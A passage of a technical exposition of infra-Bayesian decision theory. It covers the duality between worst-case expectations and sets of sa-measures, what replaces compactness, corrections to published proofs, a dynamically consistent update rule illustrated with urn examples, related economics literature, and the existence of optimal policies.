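Two closed convex sets give the same value to every continuous payoff exactly when they have the same minimal points. In a credal set, every member is minimal, so keeping only the minimal points leaves nothing out. This is because the difference between two probability distributions has total mass 0 and b = 0, so it is an sa-measure only if it is zero. In the example above, the coin with a 0.1 chance of heads is therefore minimal, even though the two extreme coins are enough to compute every value.

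The founding posts use Zorn's lemma to show that every pair lies above a minimal point, but the compactness argument given earlier doesn't need it. Minimal points are used only after the set has been reconstructed from h, to express monotonicity and the cap on λ as conditions on the set. In a sequel to the founding posts, Kosoy and Appel allow payoffs of any bounded size, which makes minimal points trivial to find. Only pairs (0, b) with b ≥ 0 give every such payoff a non-negative value, so upper completion just adds constants, and one reaches a minimal point by lowering a pair's b as far as the set allows.

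### Steps that change no bet

As in the finite model, taking the closure, convex hull or upper completion of the set leaves h unchanged. With infinitely many histories, closure leaves h unchanged because m(f) + b varies continuously with the pair (m, b) whenever f is continuous.

If a hypothesis assigns a set to each policy and the payoff is continuous, the three steps that put these sets into standard form don't change any policy's worst-case value, so they don't change the ranking of policies either. The choice of upper completion is free for payoffs between 0 and 1, because both versions give them the same values. Kosoy and Appel changed their minds about three times over which one to use, as Appel recalled in reply to a reader who asked why the theory uses sa-measures. The versions differ on payoffs outside that range, where the founding version sets h to minus infinity, so utilities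 must first be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

The steps can change the result when the agent combines sets by intersecting them. Suppose one source says that a coin has either two heads or two tails, and another says that it is fair. For a single toss, the first report is a set of two distributions and the second a set of one, and the sets don't overlap. The convex hull of the first set contains the fair coin, so replacing the set with its hull makes the reports compatible, even though no bet on a single toss distinguishes the two. Over repeated tosses, the conflict remains after taking the hull, because a mixture of an always-heads coin and an always-tails coin does not produce a sequence of independent fair tosses.

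### Beliefs about a natural number

Now let X be the natural numbers, as when the agent observes only a count with no upper limit. Every function on the natural numbers is continuous, so any payoff function with values between 0 and 1 is allowed. Let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(n), which is the largest number c such that, for every ε > 0, f(n) eventually stays above c − ε. This h is concave, monotone and normalised, and changing the payoff by at most ε at every point changes h by at most ε. So all the duality theorem's assumptions hold except the compactness of X.

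Suppose that (m, b) is a pair with a countably additive m whose value is at least h(f) for every f. If we change any payoff f so that it pays 1 on every number above k, then h of the changed payoff is 1, so the pair's value for it is at least 1. As k grows, the mass of m beyond k vanishes by countable additivity, so the pair's value for the changed payoff approaches its value for f. Hence the pair's value is at least 1 for every payoff, including the payoff 0. The pair (0, 1) meets the condition, and its value is exactly 1 for every payoff. The worst-case expectation over the set built from h is therefore the constant 1, which is not normalised.

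An agent with this h behaves as though the number is larger than any number anyone can name. For any threshold, even a million, it assigns value 1 to a bet that pays 1 if the number is above that threshold. No countably additive distribution gives these values, because each one puts most of its probability below some threshold. A finitely additive probability, which need only add up over finitely many disjoint events, can give every finite set probability 0 and the whole space probability 1. The limit inferior of f is the lowest expectation of f under any probability that does this.

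The duality needs no topology on X if finitely additive probabilities are allowed. *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, 2019) explains that every normalised, monotone linear functional is a finitely additive expectation, and that countable additivity is an additional continuity property. The paper also proves that if payoffs have an upper bound, every decision problem has a rule with the best worst case and a least favourable distribution, with no other assumption about the problem. The rule may have to randomise in a finitely additive way. In one example, a forecaster incurs a penalty for each forecast on the wrong side of 1/2. The forecaster wants to be just below 1/2, but no actual number is close enough. A finitely additive probability solves this by giving probability 1 to the open interval (1/2 − ε, 1/2) for every ε > 0.

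With finitely additive probabilities, the order of averaging can matter, as Schervish and colleagues note. Let n and k be independent random natural numbers, each of which exceeds any given number with probability 1. For any fixed n, k is larger with probability 1, so averaging over k first gives the event k > n probability 1, while averaging over n first gives it probability 0. This is awkward for a theory of agents that compute expected payoffs round by round.

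The same trouble appears on a compact space if discontinuous payoffs are allowed. Let h(f) be the limit inferior of f(x_n), where x_n is again the history whose only head is on toss n. For continuous f, h(f) is the payoff of the history without heads, so a single distribution represents h on these payoffs. For the payoff "1 if heads ever comes up", h is 1, and the argument about the natural numbers applies again. The duality therefore needs both compactness and continuous payoffs. Kosoy and Appel considered extending the theory to discontinuous payoffs but set the idea aside because it would bring in finitely additive measures, which Appel expected to cause subtle problems throughout.

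### What can stand in for compactness

The space of histories is still compact when a sensor reports any real number from 0 to 1 in every round, because a closed interval is compact and so is a product of countably many compact spaces. Compactness fails when readings are unbounded, such as counts or measurements that could be any real number. With continuous readings, the choice of weak-\* convergence matters even for a single reading. Distributions that put all their probability on 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on converge in the weak-\* sense to the distribution that puts it all on 1, but they stay at the maximum distance from it in total variation.

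For these the sequel uses Polish spaces, such as the natural numbers and the real line, which have a countable dense subset and a metric under which every Cauchy sequence converges. In place of compactness, the sequel requires h to have *compact almost-support*. This means that for every ε there is a compact set C such that the values of any two payoffs that agree on C differ by at most ε times the largest difference between the payoffs. In terms of the set, λ is bounded and, for every ε, a single compact set contains all but ε of the mass of every measure. Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, so on the natural numbers the condition means that the payoffs at finitely many numbers nearly determine every value.

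| What the agent knows about the number n | h(f) | Some set of countably additive distributions yields h | h has compact almost-support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its mean is at most 10 | lowest expectation under such distributions | yes | yes |
| Nothing | infimum of f(n) | yes | no |
| It exceeds every nameable number | limit inferior of f(n) | no | no |

In the first row, a number above 1000 has probability below 1/100 under every distribution in the set, so payoffs that agree up to 1000 have nearly the same value. In the second row, the payoff that is 1 up to k and 0 afterwards has value 0 for every k, while the payoff that is always 1 has value 1. The set in the second row, which contains all distributions over the natural numbers, is closed and convex and has well-defined worst-case expectations, but the sequel's definition excludes it.

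This exclusion matters because infra-Bayesianism relies on hypotheses that leave much of the world unconstrained. Diffractor's hypothesis that every other bit is 0 leaves the remaining bits unconstrained, but it meets the condition when each observation is a bit. If the observations are natural numbers, the corresponding hypothesis leaves half of the observations unconstrained and fails the condition. An agent can still use the set to rank policies, but theorems whose proofs depend on compactness no longer apply. One solution is to add a point at infinity, which makes the natural numbers compact. Continuous payoffs must then converge as the number grows, which excludes a payoff of 1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones.

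In a later post, Appel separates the part of the condition that the duality needs from the part that keeps sets small. Suppose h is concave and monotone, gives the payoff 0 a value of at least 0, and changes by no more than the payoff does. Then h comes from a set of a-measures exactly when, whenever payoffs decrease at every point towards a payoff f, their values under h decrease towards h(f). The limit inferior does not meet this requirement, because payoffs that are 0 up to k and 1 beyond it decrease to the payoff 0 as k grows, but their values stay at 1. On a compact space, every such h meets the requirement. By Dini's theorem, continuous functions that decrease to a continuous limit on a compact space do so uniformly, and since h is continuous, their values converge to the value of the limit.

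The matching requirement for increasing payoffs keeps the set small. The second row of the table meets the requirement for decreasing payoffs but not this one. Together, the two requirements amount to continuity of h in the strict topology. A sequence of payoffs converges in this topology if the payoffs share a common bound and converge uniformly on every compact set. This is exactly the convergence of payoffs under which expectations converge whenever the probability distributions also converge in the weak-\* sense. So a single continuity requirement replaces compactness. For payoffs between 0 and 1, some of the equivalent forms of this condition fail, but the duality theorem still holds. Appel's post omits the proofs, which were 115 pages long and available on request, so these results have had less public scrutiny than those on compact spaces.

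### What the corrections changed

The founding posts originally used the Kantorovich–Rubinstein metric, also known as the Wasserstein metric, to measure the distance between measures. This distance is the largest difference in expected value over payoffs between −1 and 1 whose change from one history to another never exceeds the distance between the two histories. On a compact space, the metric gives the same convergence as weak-\* for ordinary measures, but not for signed ones. For example, suppose γ = 1/2 and the k-th signed measure puts mass 4^k on a history whose first head comes in round 4k and −4^k on the history without heads. The two histories are 16^−k apart, so the k-th measure is within 4^−k of zero, and the sequence converges to zero in the metric. But the continuous payoff that pays 2^(−t/4) if the first head comes in round t, and 0 if heads never comes, has expected value 4^k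 × 2^−k = 2^k under the k-th measure. This grows without limit, so the sequence does not converge weak-\*.

Appel replaced the definition with weak-\* convergence. The correction matters less for sa-measures than for signed measures in general. In a convergent sequence of sa-measures, b is bounded, so the negative mass is bounded. The total mass also converges, so the positive mass is bounded too. For signed measures with bounded positive and negative mass on a compact space, the two kinds of convergence coincide. The example above falls outside this case only because a pair with negative mass 4^k needs b of at least 4^k, so b is unbounded.

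The second correction concerned the distance between whole hypotheses. The founding posts took the largest difference between the h of one infradistribution and the h of the other, over all payoffs. For single distributions this is total variation, which Appel had rejected for measures. The sequel divides each difference by the payoff's steepness or size, whichever is greater, if that exceeds 1. Two worlds that differ only from round 1000 onwards are then close. *LBIT Proofs 7 Propositions 48 52*, a set of proof notes, uses the resulting notion of convergence to argue that the infradistributions over a Polish space form a Polish space. Appel later replaced the payoff's size with its square, so that large payoffs count for less. For payoffs between 0 and 1 the two formulas give the same number. Appel left open whether the infradistributions defined on such payoffs form a Polish space when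 X is not compact.

The most serious error was in the sequel's proof of the duality. It treated every continuous linear functional on bounded continuous payoffs as a countably additive measure, which is true on compact spaces but false on the natural numbers. Appel found the limit inferior example and concluded that the proof had used the wrong topology on payoffs. The theorem is still true as stated, because it also assumes compact almost-support. Suppose a hyperplane with constant term b lies above h, and let f be 0 on the compact set for ε and 1 on all other numbers. The sequel allows negative payoffs, and h(−t·f) is at least −εt for every t > 0, so the hyperplane's mass outside the compact set is at most ε + b/t. Since t can be arbitrarily large, that mass is at most ε. This holds for every ε, so the hyperplane's linear functional is countably additive.

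These corrections did not change the value of a given policy under a given set of beliefs, because that value is an infimum over the set and its definition uses no topology. They also did not affect the duality for agents with finitely many actions and observations, whose histories form a compact space. They did overturn the reading that, when an agent has unboundedly many possible observations, valuations that are concave, monotone, normalised and continuous in the ordinary sense are enough to show that it acts on a set of countably additive beliefs. Such an agent need not be acting on any such set.

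## Updating on an observation

An infradistribution and its worst-case expectation h determine each other, so an update rule can start from either. The obvious rule, which conditions each distribution in the set on the observation by Bayes' rule, can lead an agent to abandon its own plans, even when there are only three outcomes.

An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 balls that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it isn't, the agent bets on red or on blue. For each β between 0 and 2/3, the credal set contains the distribution that assigns probability 1/3 to red, β to blue and 2/3 − β to yellow.

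Suppose a yellow ball pays 1 whatever the agent bets on. Before the draw, the plan to bet on blue pays 1 unless the ball is red, so it pays with probability 2/3 under every distribution in the set. The plan to bet on red pays 1 unless the ball is blue, so in the worst case it pays with probability only 1/3. The agent therefore plans to bet on blue. It then learns that the ball is not yellow. After conditioning, the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + β), which can be as low as 1/3, and the probability of blue is β/(1/3 + β), which can be as low as 0. The agent now bets on red, which lowers its worst-case expected payoff, as calculated before the draw, from 2/3 to 1/3.

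Conditioning causes the switch by discarding the payoff on yellow. Before the draw, an urn with few blue balls did not hurt the blue plan, because such an urn has many yellow balls. After conditioning, the yellow balls no longer make up for the missing blue ones.

### The rule and dynamic consistency

The infra-Bayesian rule keeps the payoff on yellow in the calculation. Let E be the event the agent observes. Once E has happened, the agent only needs to value payoffs f defined on E, but h applies to payoffs defined everywhere. So the rule also uses an off-event payoff g, which is what the agent receives if E does not happen. Let f ⋆ g be the payoff that equals f on E and g off E.

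The value h(f ⋆ g) ranks the options correctly but is not normalised. The usual normalisation then gives the update:

(h|g)(f) = [h(f ⋆ g) − h(0 ⋆ g)] / [h(1 ⋆ g) − h(0 ⋆ g)]

For a single distribution, h(f ⋆ g) is the expected payoff from E plus the expected payoff from outside it. The outside part cancels, the denominator P is the probability of E, and the formula becomes the ordinary conditional expectation. With a set of distributions, g can affect which distribution is the worst, so the outside part does not cancel.

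Multiplying out the formula gives

h(f ⋆ g) = h(0 ⋆ g) + P · (h|g)(f).

Neither h(0 ⋆ g) nor P depends on f. So if P is positive, payoffs on E have the same ranking before and after the update, with g as the payoff off E. This is dynamic consistency. The proof takes no limits and does not use the fact that h is a worst-case expectation. A reader of the founding posts suggested studying Hurwicz's rule, which values a bet at a weighted average of its best and worst cases. The same algebra shows that this rule is also dynamically consistent.

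The result depends on g being what the agent's plan yields off the event. When the agent has seen a finite history, E is the set of infinite histories that begin with it, and different ways of continuing give different payoffs on E. If a hypothesis is given by a set of environments, then under environment e a policy is worth p·v + w, where p is the chance of reaching the finite history, v is the value of the continuation, and w is what the policy earns on all other histories. Only v depends on the continuation. After the update, the a-measure for e has total mass p and constant w, up to normalisation. If the world contains a predictor that reacts to the continuation, w can also depend on the continuation, and a single fixed g is no longer enough.

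Updating on E and then on a later event F inside E, using the same g, gives the same result as a single update on F. The second update takes a ratio of differences between values from the first, so the subtracted constant and P both cancel.

Updating preserves the properties that the duality theorem requires. If h is monotone and concave, so is the updated h, because f ⋆ g rises when f does and extending a mixture of two payoffs on E gives the same mixture of their extensions. If h never changes by more than L times the largest change in payoff, the updated h never changes by more than L/P times that change. So if λ is bounded before an update, it is still bounded afterward, though the bound may be larger.

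### What the constant terms do

In the urn, let r, u and g be the payoffs on red, blue and yellow. The table shows how the update on "not yellow" depends on g.

| g on yellow | Red and blue plans beforehand | P | Updated value of a bet on red | Updated value of a bet on blue | Updated h(f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 and 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | r |
| 1/2 | 1/3 and 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | r/2 + min(u, 1/2) |
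| 1 | 1/3 and 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 | r/3 + 2u/3 |

Each update agrees with the plan made for the same g. An agent that always used g = 1 would be inconsistent, because when yellow pays nothing the plan is to bet on red.

In terms of sets, the update takes each pair (m, b), removes the mass of m outside E, and adds the expected payoff from outside E to b. It then subtracts h(0 ⋆ g) from b and divides both m and b by P. With g = 1, the distribution that gives blue probability β becomes a pair with mass 1/3 on red, mass β on blue, and b = 2/3 − β. A bet on blue is worth β + (2/3 − β) = 2/3 under every such pair. Without the b terms, the bet's worst case would be 0, at β = 0.

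In this case, though, the agent no longer needs the constants after the update. Payoffs on blue are at most 1, so no other pair gives a payoff a lower value than the pair with β = 2/3, whose constant is 0. The updated infradistribution is the single distribution with chances of 1/3 and 2/3, which is crisp. When g = 1/2, by contrast, a payoff of 1/2 on both colours has an updated value of 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4, whereas any credal set would value it at 1/2. Two pairs produce the updated values. One has mass 1/2 on red and constant b = 1/2, and the other has mass 1/2 on red, mass 1 on blue and no constant. Neither is a probability distribution, since their total masses are 1/2 and 3/2.

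The value 3/4 is the share of P that the payoff secures, not an amount of payoff. The founding posts describe P as how much the agent has at stake in the event. Raising the payoff on blue above 1/2 secures nothing more, because the worst urn then has yellow balls in place of the blue ones.

Constants can also survive when g = 1, if the share of red balls is unknown too. Suppose that an urn is either half red and half yellow, or one quarter red and three quarters blue, and the agent learns "not yellow". A bet that pays 1 on blue has updated value 1/2, which comes from the half-yellow urn. A bet that pays 1/2 on blue has updated value 3/8, which comes from the other urn. A credal set would value the second bet at half the first, 1/4. Updating a crisp infradistribution usually produces one that is not crisp, as Kosoy told a reader who asked whether the agent simply updates each distribution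 in its set.

### Priors over several hypotheses

When the agent has a prior that gives hypothesis i weight ζ_i, its worst-case expectation is h = Σ ζ_i h_i. The founding posts prove a version of Bayes' rule for this case, under the name "InfraBayes". It follows from the same rearrangement. Let P_i be the denominator for hypothesis i. Then h_i(f ⋆ g) − h_i(0 ⋆ g) equals P_i · (h_i|g)(f), and summing over the hypotheses gives

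(h|g)(f) = Σ ζ_i P_i (h_i|g)(f) / Σ ζ_i P_i.

The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by P_i, which acts as the likelihood. If P_i is 0, then by monotonicity h_i(f ⋆ g) = h_i(0 ⋆ g) for every f, so the hypothesis contributes nothing. The update needs no topology on histories, since it is arithmetic when there are finitely many hypotheses, and when there are countably many the only limits are those of series whose terms never exceed ζ_i.

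Suppose the urn hypothesis has a prior weight of 1/2, and the other 1/2 goes to a rival on which exactly 10 balls are blue and 50 are yellow. The rival is a single distribution, so its P is the chance of "not yellow", 4/9, whatever g is. With g = 1, the urn hypothesis has P = 1, and the new weights are 9/13 for it and 4/13 for the rival. A bet on blue is then worth 9/13 × 2/3 + 4/13 × 1/4 = 7/13, and a bet on red 6/13. Before the observation, the blue plan was worth 2/3 and the red plan 11/18, so the update leaves their order unchanged. With g = 0, the urn hypothesis has P = 1/3, and the weights are 3/7 for it and 4/7 for the rival. The same prior and observation can therefore favour different hypotheses, depending on what a yellow ball would have paid.

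This will seem wrong to many readers, since evidence is supposed to bear on what the world is like, not on what the agent stood to win. *Robust Maximum Likelihood Updating* illustrates the conflict with an urn of 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, and an agent initially indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue. Both bets pay the same if the ball is green, so dynamic consistency requires the agent to stay indifferent after learning "not green". But the news also suggests that the urn has more blue balls than green, which is a reason to prefer the bet on blue.

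The infra-Bayesian rule preserves dynamic consistency. Within a single credal set, observing "not yellow" provides no evidence about β. The update behaves as if the urn had no blue balls when g = 0 and no yellow balls when g = 1. To learn the proportion from draws, an agent has to treat different proportions as separate hypotheses with prior weights, because only those weights change with how well each hypothesis fits. Even then, as the example shows, the change can depend on g when a hypothesis is not a single distribution.

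### Events with a worst-case probability of zero

The formula fails when P is 0, which can also happen with three outcomes. Suppose the agent learns that the ball is blue, and other colours pay nothing. Then h(f ⋆ 0) is the infimum of β·f(blue), which is 0 for every f, so the update is 0/0, even though every distribution except the one with β = 0 gives blue a positive probability. For a credal set, P is the lowest probability of the event when g = 0 and the highest when g = 1. With g = 1, blue therefore has P = 2/3 and the update is defined.

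The failure affects the hypotheses infra-Bayesianism was designed for, which leave part of the world unconstrained. Under Diffractor's hypothesis, for example, every other bit is 0 and the rest are unconstrained. Suppose the agent has just seen the first unconstrained bit come up 1. If the agent would have received a constant payoff c had the bit been 0, then h(1 ⋆ c) = c and h(0 ⋆ c) = 0, so P = c. When c = 0, the hypothesis loses all its weight in the prior, even though it is consistent with the observation.

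Dynamic consistency requires this. If the other branch was worth 0, the worst case for the whole plan was already 0, and nothing the agent does on this branch could have raised it. The hypothesis no longer affects the agent's choices, which doesn't mean it has been refuted, so the new weights are not degrees of belief.

An update can also be well defined but unstable. If two versions of h differ by at most ε on every payoff, the numerator and denominator each change by at most 2ε. Since the updated value lies between 0 and 1, the two updated values then differ by at most 4ε/P. An error of 0.001 therefore changes the updated value by at most 0.008 when P is 1/2, but it can dominate the result when P is 0.001.

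### Continuous events and sharp ones

Topology matters here because the founding posts define h only for continuous payoffs, and the payoff f ⋆ g can be discontinuous at the boundary of E even if f and g are continuous.

Updating on a finite history never makes f ⋆ g discontinuous. Let E be the set of infinite histories that begin with a given finite history of t rounds. Any history at distance less than γ^(t−1) from a member of E agrees with it in the first t rounds and so belongs to E. Any history that close to a non-member is also a non-member. E is therefore open and closed, so its indicator function and f ⋆ g are continuous. The argument also works with infinitely many possible observations, provided they are discrete, so an agent that observes only discrete symbols never needs more than the formula above.

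If a sensor can report any real number from 0 to 1, the indicator of "the reading is above 0.7" has a jump, because the only subsets of that interval that are both closed and open are the empty set and the interval itself. One can still compute the infimum of expected payoffs, but replacing a set by its closure can then change the answer. For example, if the agent already knows that the reading is above 0.7, its set contains all distributions on such readings. Observing "above 0.7" with g = 0 gives it no new information, so the update leaves h unchanged. The closure of the set also contains the distribution that puts all its probability on exactly 0.7, under which the event has probability 0. P is therefore 0 for the closed set, and the update fails.

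The founding posts avoid this by updating on a continuous likelihood function L, which gives the probability that each point x would produce the observation. They enlarge the space with a yes-or-no signal that comes up "yes" at x with probability L(x). The event "yes" is both closed and open in the enlarged space, so the original formula applies to it. In the original space, f ⋆ g becomes L·f + (1 − L)·g, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The algebra for dynamic consistency and for mixtures of hypotheses also carries over, because it never used the fact that each point is either in E or outside it.

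In the sensor example, suppose the probability that an alarm rings rises linearly from 0 at a reading of 0.6 to 1 at a reading of 0.8. At 0.7 the probability is 1/2, so with g = 0, P is 1/2 for both the set and its closure. Requiring a continuous likelihood loses little in practice, since physical instruments have some noise and a display with finitely many digits is a discrete signal. But the requirement is essential if the agent's state space is a continuum and the theory is to treat a set and its closure as one hypothesis.

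### When the updated set is not closed

The update rule for h does not involve closure. In the founding posts, the matching rule for sets transforms every pair, then takes the closure and the upper completion. The closure is redundant if λ is bounded on the original set. Otherwise it can add a pair, even with only two outcomes.

Let a payoff be u at outcome x and v at outcome y, and let h = ½u + ½√(uv). This h is concave, monotone, continuous and normalised, so it comes from an infradistribution. Since √(uv) is the infimum of ½(tu + v/t) over all t > 0, h is determined by one pair for each t, consisting of a measure with mass ½ + t/4 on x and 1/(4t) on y, and a constant term of zero.

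To update on x with g = 0, we set v to 0, which gives h = ½u, so P is ½ and the updated value of u is u. In the set of pairs, removing the mass on y and dividing by ½ leaves mass 1 + t/2 on x, which is above 1 for every t > 0. The pair with mass exactly 1 and constant term 0 is missing, because it would have to come from a pair with infinite mass on y. Taking the closure adds this pair but changes no values, because the infimum of (1 + t/2)·u over t > 0 is already u. Under this report's grading, the closure therefore matters only for attaining the infimum.

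A cap on λ rules the example out. If the updated pairs converge, one can pick a minimal point below each original pair. Because λ is capped, these minimal points lie in a compact set, so a subsequence of them converges, and the update of its limit lies at or below the limit of the updated pairs. *Proofs Section 2 3 Updates Decision Theory* uses this argument for belief functions, where closing the updated sets adds no new pairs apart from some that involve Nirvana, an outcome of infinite reward that the theory uses to model predictors.

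A prior over infinitely many hypotheses causes no new difficulty. Let L_i be the cap for hypothesis i, and suppose the sum of ζ_i L_i is finite, which is the founding posts' condition for a bounded mixture. After an update, the weights become ζ_i P_i / P and the caps become L_i / P_i. The P_i cancel, so the new sum is the old one divided by P, which is still finite.

### Earlier rules for the same problem

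The founding posts claimed as new both the constants that make updating dynamically consistent and the link to reinforcement learning. Kosoy later withdrew part of the first claim, saying that the correct rule already appears in Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), as a rule for orderings of actions and without a-measures or functionals. Kosoy considered the main novelty to be combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory, and doubted that learning guarantees needed a good update rule at all, since good learning algorithms seemed to matter more in practice.

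Gilboa and Schmeidler also define maximum-likelihood rules for sets of distributions, which apply Bayes' rule only to the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability. In the urn with 30 red balls, "not yellow" is most probable when β = 2/3, so such a rule gives chances of 1/3 for red and 2/3 for blue. This is the infra-Bayesian update with g = 1, and it is wrong in the same way if yellow in fact pays nothing.

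*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) makes explicit how updating depends on the rest of the plan. Its example is an urn of 120 balls, 40 of them black and the others red or yellow, with a credal set in which the chance of red runs from 1/4 to 5/12. Conditioning every distribution on the ball not being yellow gives black a chance between 4/9 and 4/7, so the agent prefers to bet on black. But if yellow pays 1 on either bet, the agent preferred red before the observation. The paper's remedy is to apply Bayes' rule to only some of the distributions, which depend on the choice problem. If yellow pays nothing, the agent may keep distributions that give black a chance between 1/2 and 4/7 after conditioning. If yellow pays 1, it may keep those that give black a chance between 4/9 and 1/2.

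The infra-Bayesian update falls within both ranges, at their outer ends, giving black a chance of 4/7 when yellow pays nothing and 4/9 when yellow pays 1. Although the two ranges share the value 1/2, Hanany and Klibanoff show that no fixed update works for both problems once they add a third option that pays 19/36 on black and on red. Consistency then requires black to have a chance of at least 19/36 in one problem and at most 17/36 in the other.

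Their notion of consistency is weaker than the infra-Bayesian one. It requires only that the agent's chosen plan remain optimal among the available plans that agree with it off the event. They also consider the stronger requirement that the whole ordering of such plans be preserved, and they prove that no rule that outputs a set of conditional distributions can satisfy it. In their counterexample, with payoffs divided by ten to fit the scale from 0 to 1, every plan gives 0.1 on yellow, and the available plans are those whose payoffs b on black and r on red satisfy 4b + 3r ≤ 2.9. One plan that is optimal beforehand gives 0.5 on black and 0.3 on red. For it to remain optimal after the agent observes "not yellow", the agent must give black a weight of 4/7 when evaluating plans with a higher payoff on black than on red.

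One plan yields 0.4 on black and 0.3 on red, and another yields 0.675 on black and nothing on red. Both were worth 0.25 before the update. With a weight of 4/7 on black, the first is worth about 0.357 and the second about 0.386, so the second is now better.

The infra-Bayesian update with g = 0.1 keeps the tie. It consists of a pair with mass 5/9 on black, 5/12 on red and a constant of 1/36, and a pair with mass 5/9 on black, 25/36 on red and no constant. The first pair gives the lower value for the plan that pays on red, the second gives the lower value for the plan that does not, and both plans have value 0.375. A set of conditional distributions cannot express the constant of 1/36. So the posts did add something to the earlier rules. Their updated belief is the same kind of object as the original, preserves every comparison, and depends on the other options only through g.

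Hanany and Klibanoff put no topology on the states of the world, and their probabilities need only be finitely additive. They require the set of available plans to be compact, so that an optimal one exists. They also restrict updating to events that have positive probability under every distribution in the set, which excludes events like drawing a blue ball from the urn with 30 red balls. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) turns their update rules into algorithms that take the available payoffs, an optimal plan, or both as inputs.

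Other economists kept the simple rule but restricted the events it applies to. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* recounts that Epstein and Schneider, who required a stronger form of dynamic consistency, had to limit updating to "rectangular" events to keep the theory from reducing to ordinary expected utility. An event is rectangular if the credal set allows any possible chance of the event to be combined with any possible conditional distribution given the event. In the urn, "not yellow" is not rectangular, because the single unknown β fixes both the chance of "not yellow" and the chance of blue given "not yellow".

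The coin whose chance of heads is at most 1/4 in every round, whatever came before, does have this property. Suppose the first toss lands tails. Let v be the worst-case value of a continuation after tails, and A the worst-case value of what the agent would have received after heads. Before the toss, the plan was worth the minimum of pA + (1 − p)v over chances p from 0 to 1/4. This minimum rises whenever v does, whatever A is. Conditioning every distribution separately therefore ranks the continuations as the infra-Bayesian update does, and the agent can ignore g when it chooses.

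### Repeated updating and compactness

The results above concern a finite number of updates. Compactness matters for whether a credal set settles down when the agent updates it endlessly, because that is a question about limits. Caprio, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?*, treat an update as a map from credal sets to credal sets and look for its fixed points, the sets that the map leaves unchanged. They measure the distance between two credal sets by the Hausdorff distance, which is the farthest that any member of either set lies from the other set. They prove that a fixed point exists if the space of outcomes is a compact metric space and the map is continuous in this distance.

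This theorem fails without compactness. Suppose the agent has beliefs about a counter that can show any natural number, and each update adds 1 to the count. This map preserves distances, so it is continuous. If one update left a credal set unchanged, k updates would too, so every distribution in the set would give probability 0 to all numbers below k. This would hold for every k, so each distribution would give probability 0 to every natural number, which is impossible for a countably additive probability distribution. Adding a point at infinity makes the space compact and gives the map a fixed point, which is certainty that the counter is at infinity.

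Compactness alone is not enough, even with two outcomes. Caprio and colleagues give a counterexample in which a credal set is an interval of chances. The map moves the interval up by a fixed step δ if its upper end is below 1 − δ, and otherwise moves it down by δ, cutting it off at 0. With δ = 0.1, the interval from 0.2 to 0.4 moves up until it runs from 0.7 to 0.9, then alternates forever between that position and 0.6 to 0.8. The interval never settles because the map is discontinuous.

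They also show that a stronger condition on the map can replace compactness. If each update brings any two credal sets closer together, by an amount that depends suitably on how far apart they were, then on any Polish space there is exactly one fixed point and repeated updating converges to it from every starting set. Their simulation starts from three normal distributions for an unknown mean and repeatedly applies Bayes' rule to each with the same data. The three variances shrink towards 0 and the means approach the average of the data. This seems to illustrate the stronger condition better than the compact case, since a normal distribution spreads over the whole real line.

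These theorems apply only indirectly to an infra-Bayesian agent. They concern one map applied repeatedly, and Caprio and colleagues remark that an agent seldom keeps receiving the same evidence. An agent that acts in the world applies a different map in every round, with a different P and often a different g, and its updated beliefs are generally not credal sets.

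## Whether an optimal policy exists when hypotheses are sets of environments

The infra-Bayesian update keeps an agent to the plan it chose beforehand, so the agent must first have a plan. Let V(π) be the worst-case expected utility of a policy π under a causal law, meaning the infimum of its expected utility over the environments in the set that defines the law. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, so the values V(π) have a least upper bound, v\*, and for any positive error some policy has a value within that error of v\*. An optimal policy is one whose value is exactly v\*, so the premises of the existence proof can matter only for whether some policy attains v\*.

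The claim needs a proof only if the game never stops, since a game of fixed length has finitely many policies.

### The topological proof

In the third part of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb proves that an optimal policy exists for causal laws with finitely many actions and observations. The proof relies on the policy space being compact and on the causal law and the utility being continuous.

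A policy picks one of finitely many actions after each finite history, so the space of policies is a product of finite sets. Any product of compact spaces is compact (Tychonoff's theorem), so the space of policies is compact. A sequence of policies converges to π if, at each finite history, the policies eventually all take π's action. Merging policies that differ only at histories they never reach keeps the space compact, because the merged space is a continuous image of the original.

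Continuity of the law means that policies that agree for a long time have credal sets that are close together. Suppose that π and π′ take the same action after every history of fewer than T rounds. In any environment, the two policies then give the same probability to each class of infinite histories that share their first T rounds. If a payoff's values at any two histories differ by at most the distance between them, the payoff varies by at most γ^T within a class, so its expected values under the two policies differ by at most γ^T. This bound is the same for every environment, so the two credal sets are at most γ^T apart in the Hausdorff distance.

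It follows that V is continuous when the utility is continuous. Let the policies π_n converge to π. The credal set of π contains a worst distribution, and for large n the credal set of π_n has a member close to it, so the limit of the values V(π_n) cannot exceed V(π). The worst distributions for the policies π_n also have a convergent subsequence whose limit lies in the credal set of π, so the limit of the values cannot be below V(π) either. A continuous function on a compact space attains its maximum, so an optimal policy exists.

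An existence proof does not need V to be fully continuous, only that V cannot drop suddenly at a limit. Under that condition, if the policies π_n converge to π and their values V(π_n) approach v\*, then V(π) equals v\*. The proof does not have to exclude sudden rises, and the compactness of the credal sets is used only to exclude them, so the proof does not need that compactness.

Gelb's result is a special case of a result about belief functions in the founding posts. Those posts make continuity one of the conditions on a belief function, because a world that reacts to the policy itself can violate it. For causal laws, however, Gelb can prove continuity.

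### A proof that counts rounds

The γ^T bound gives a shorter proof, which needs no distance between distributions or between sets of them. If two policies π and π′ agree for the first T rounds, they give every T-round history the same probability in any given environment, so with discounted rewards their expected utilities in that environment differ by at most γ^T. The infima of these utilities over a set of environments then also differ by at most γ^T, and so do V(π) and V(π′).

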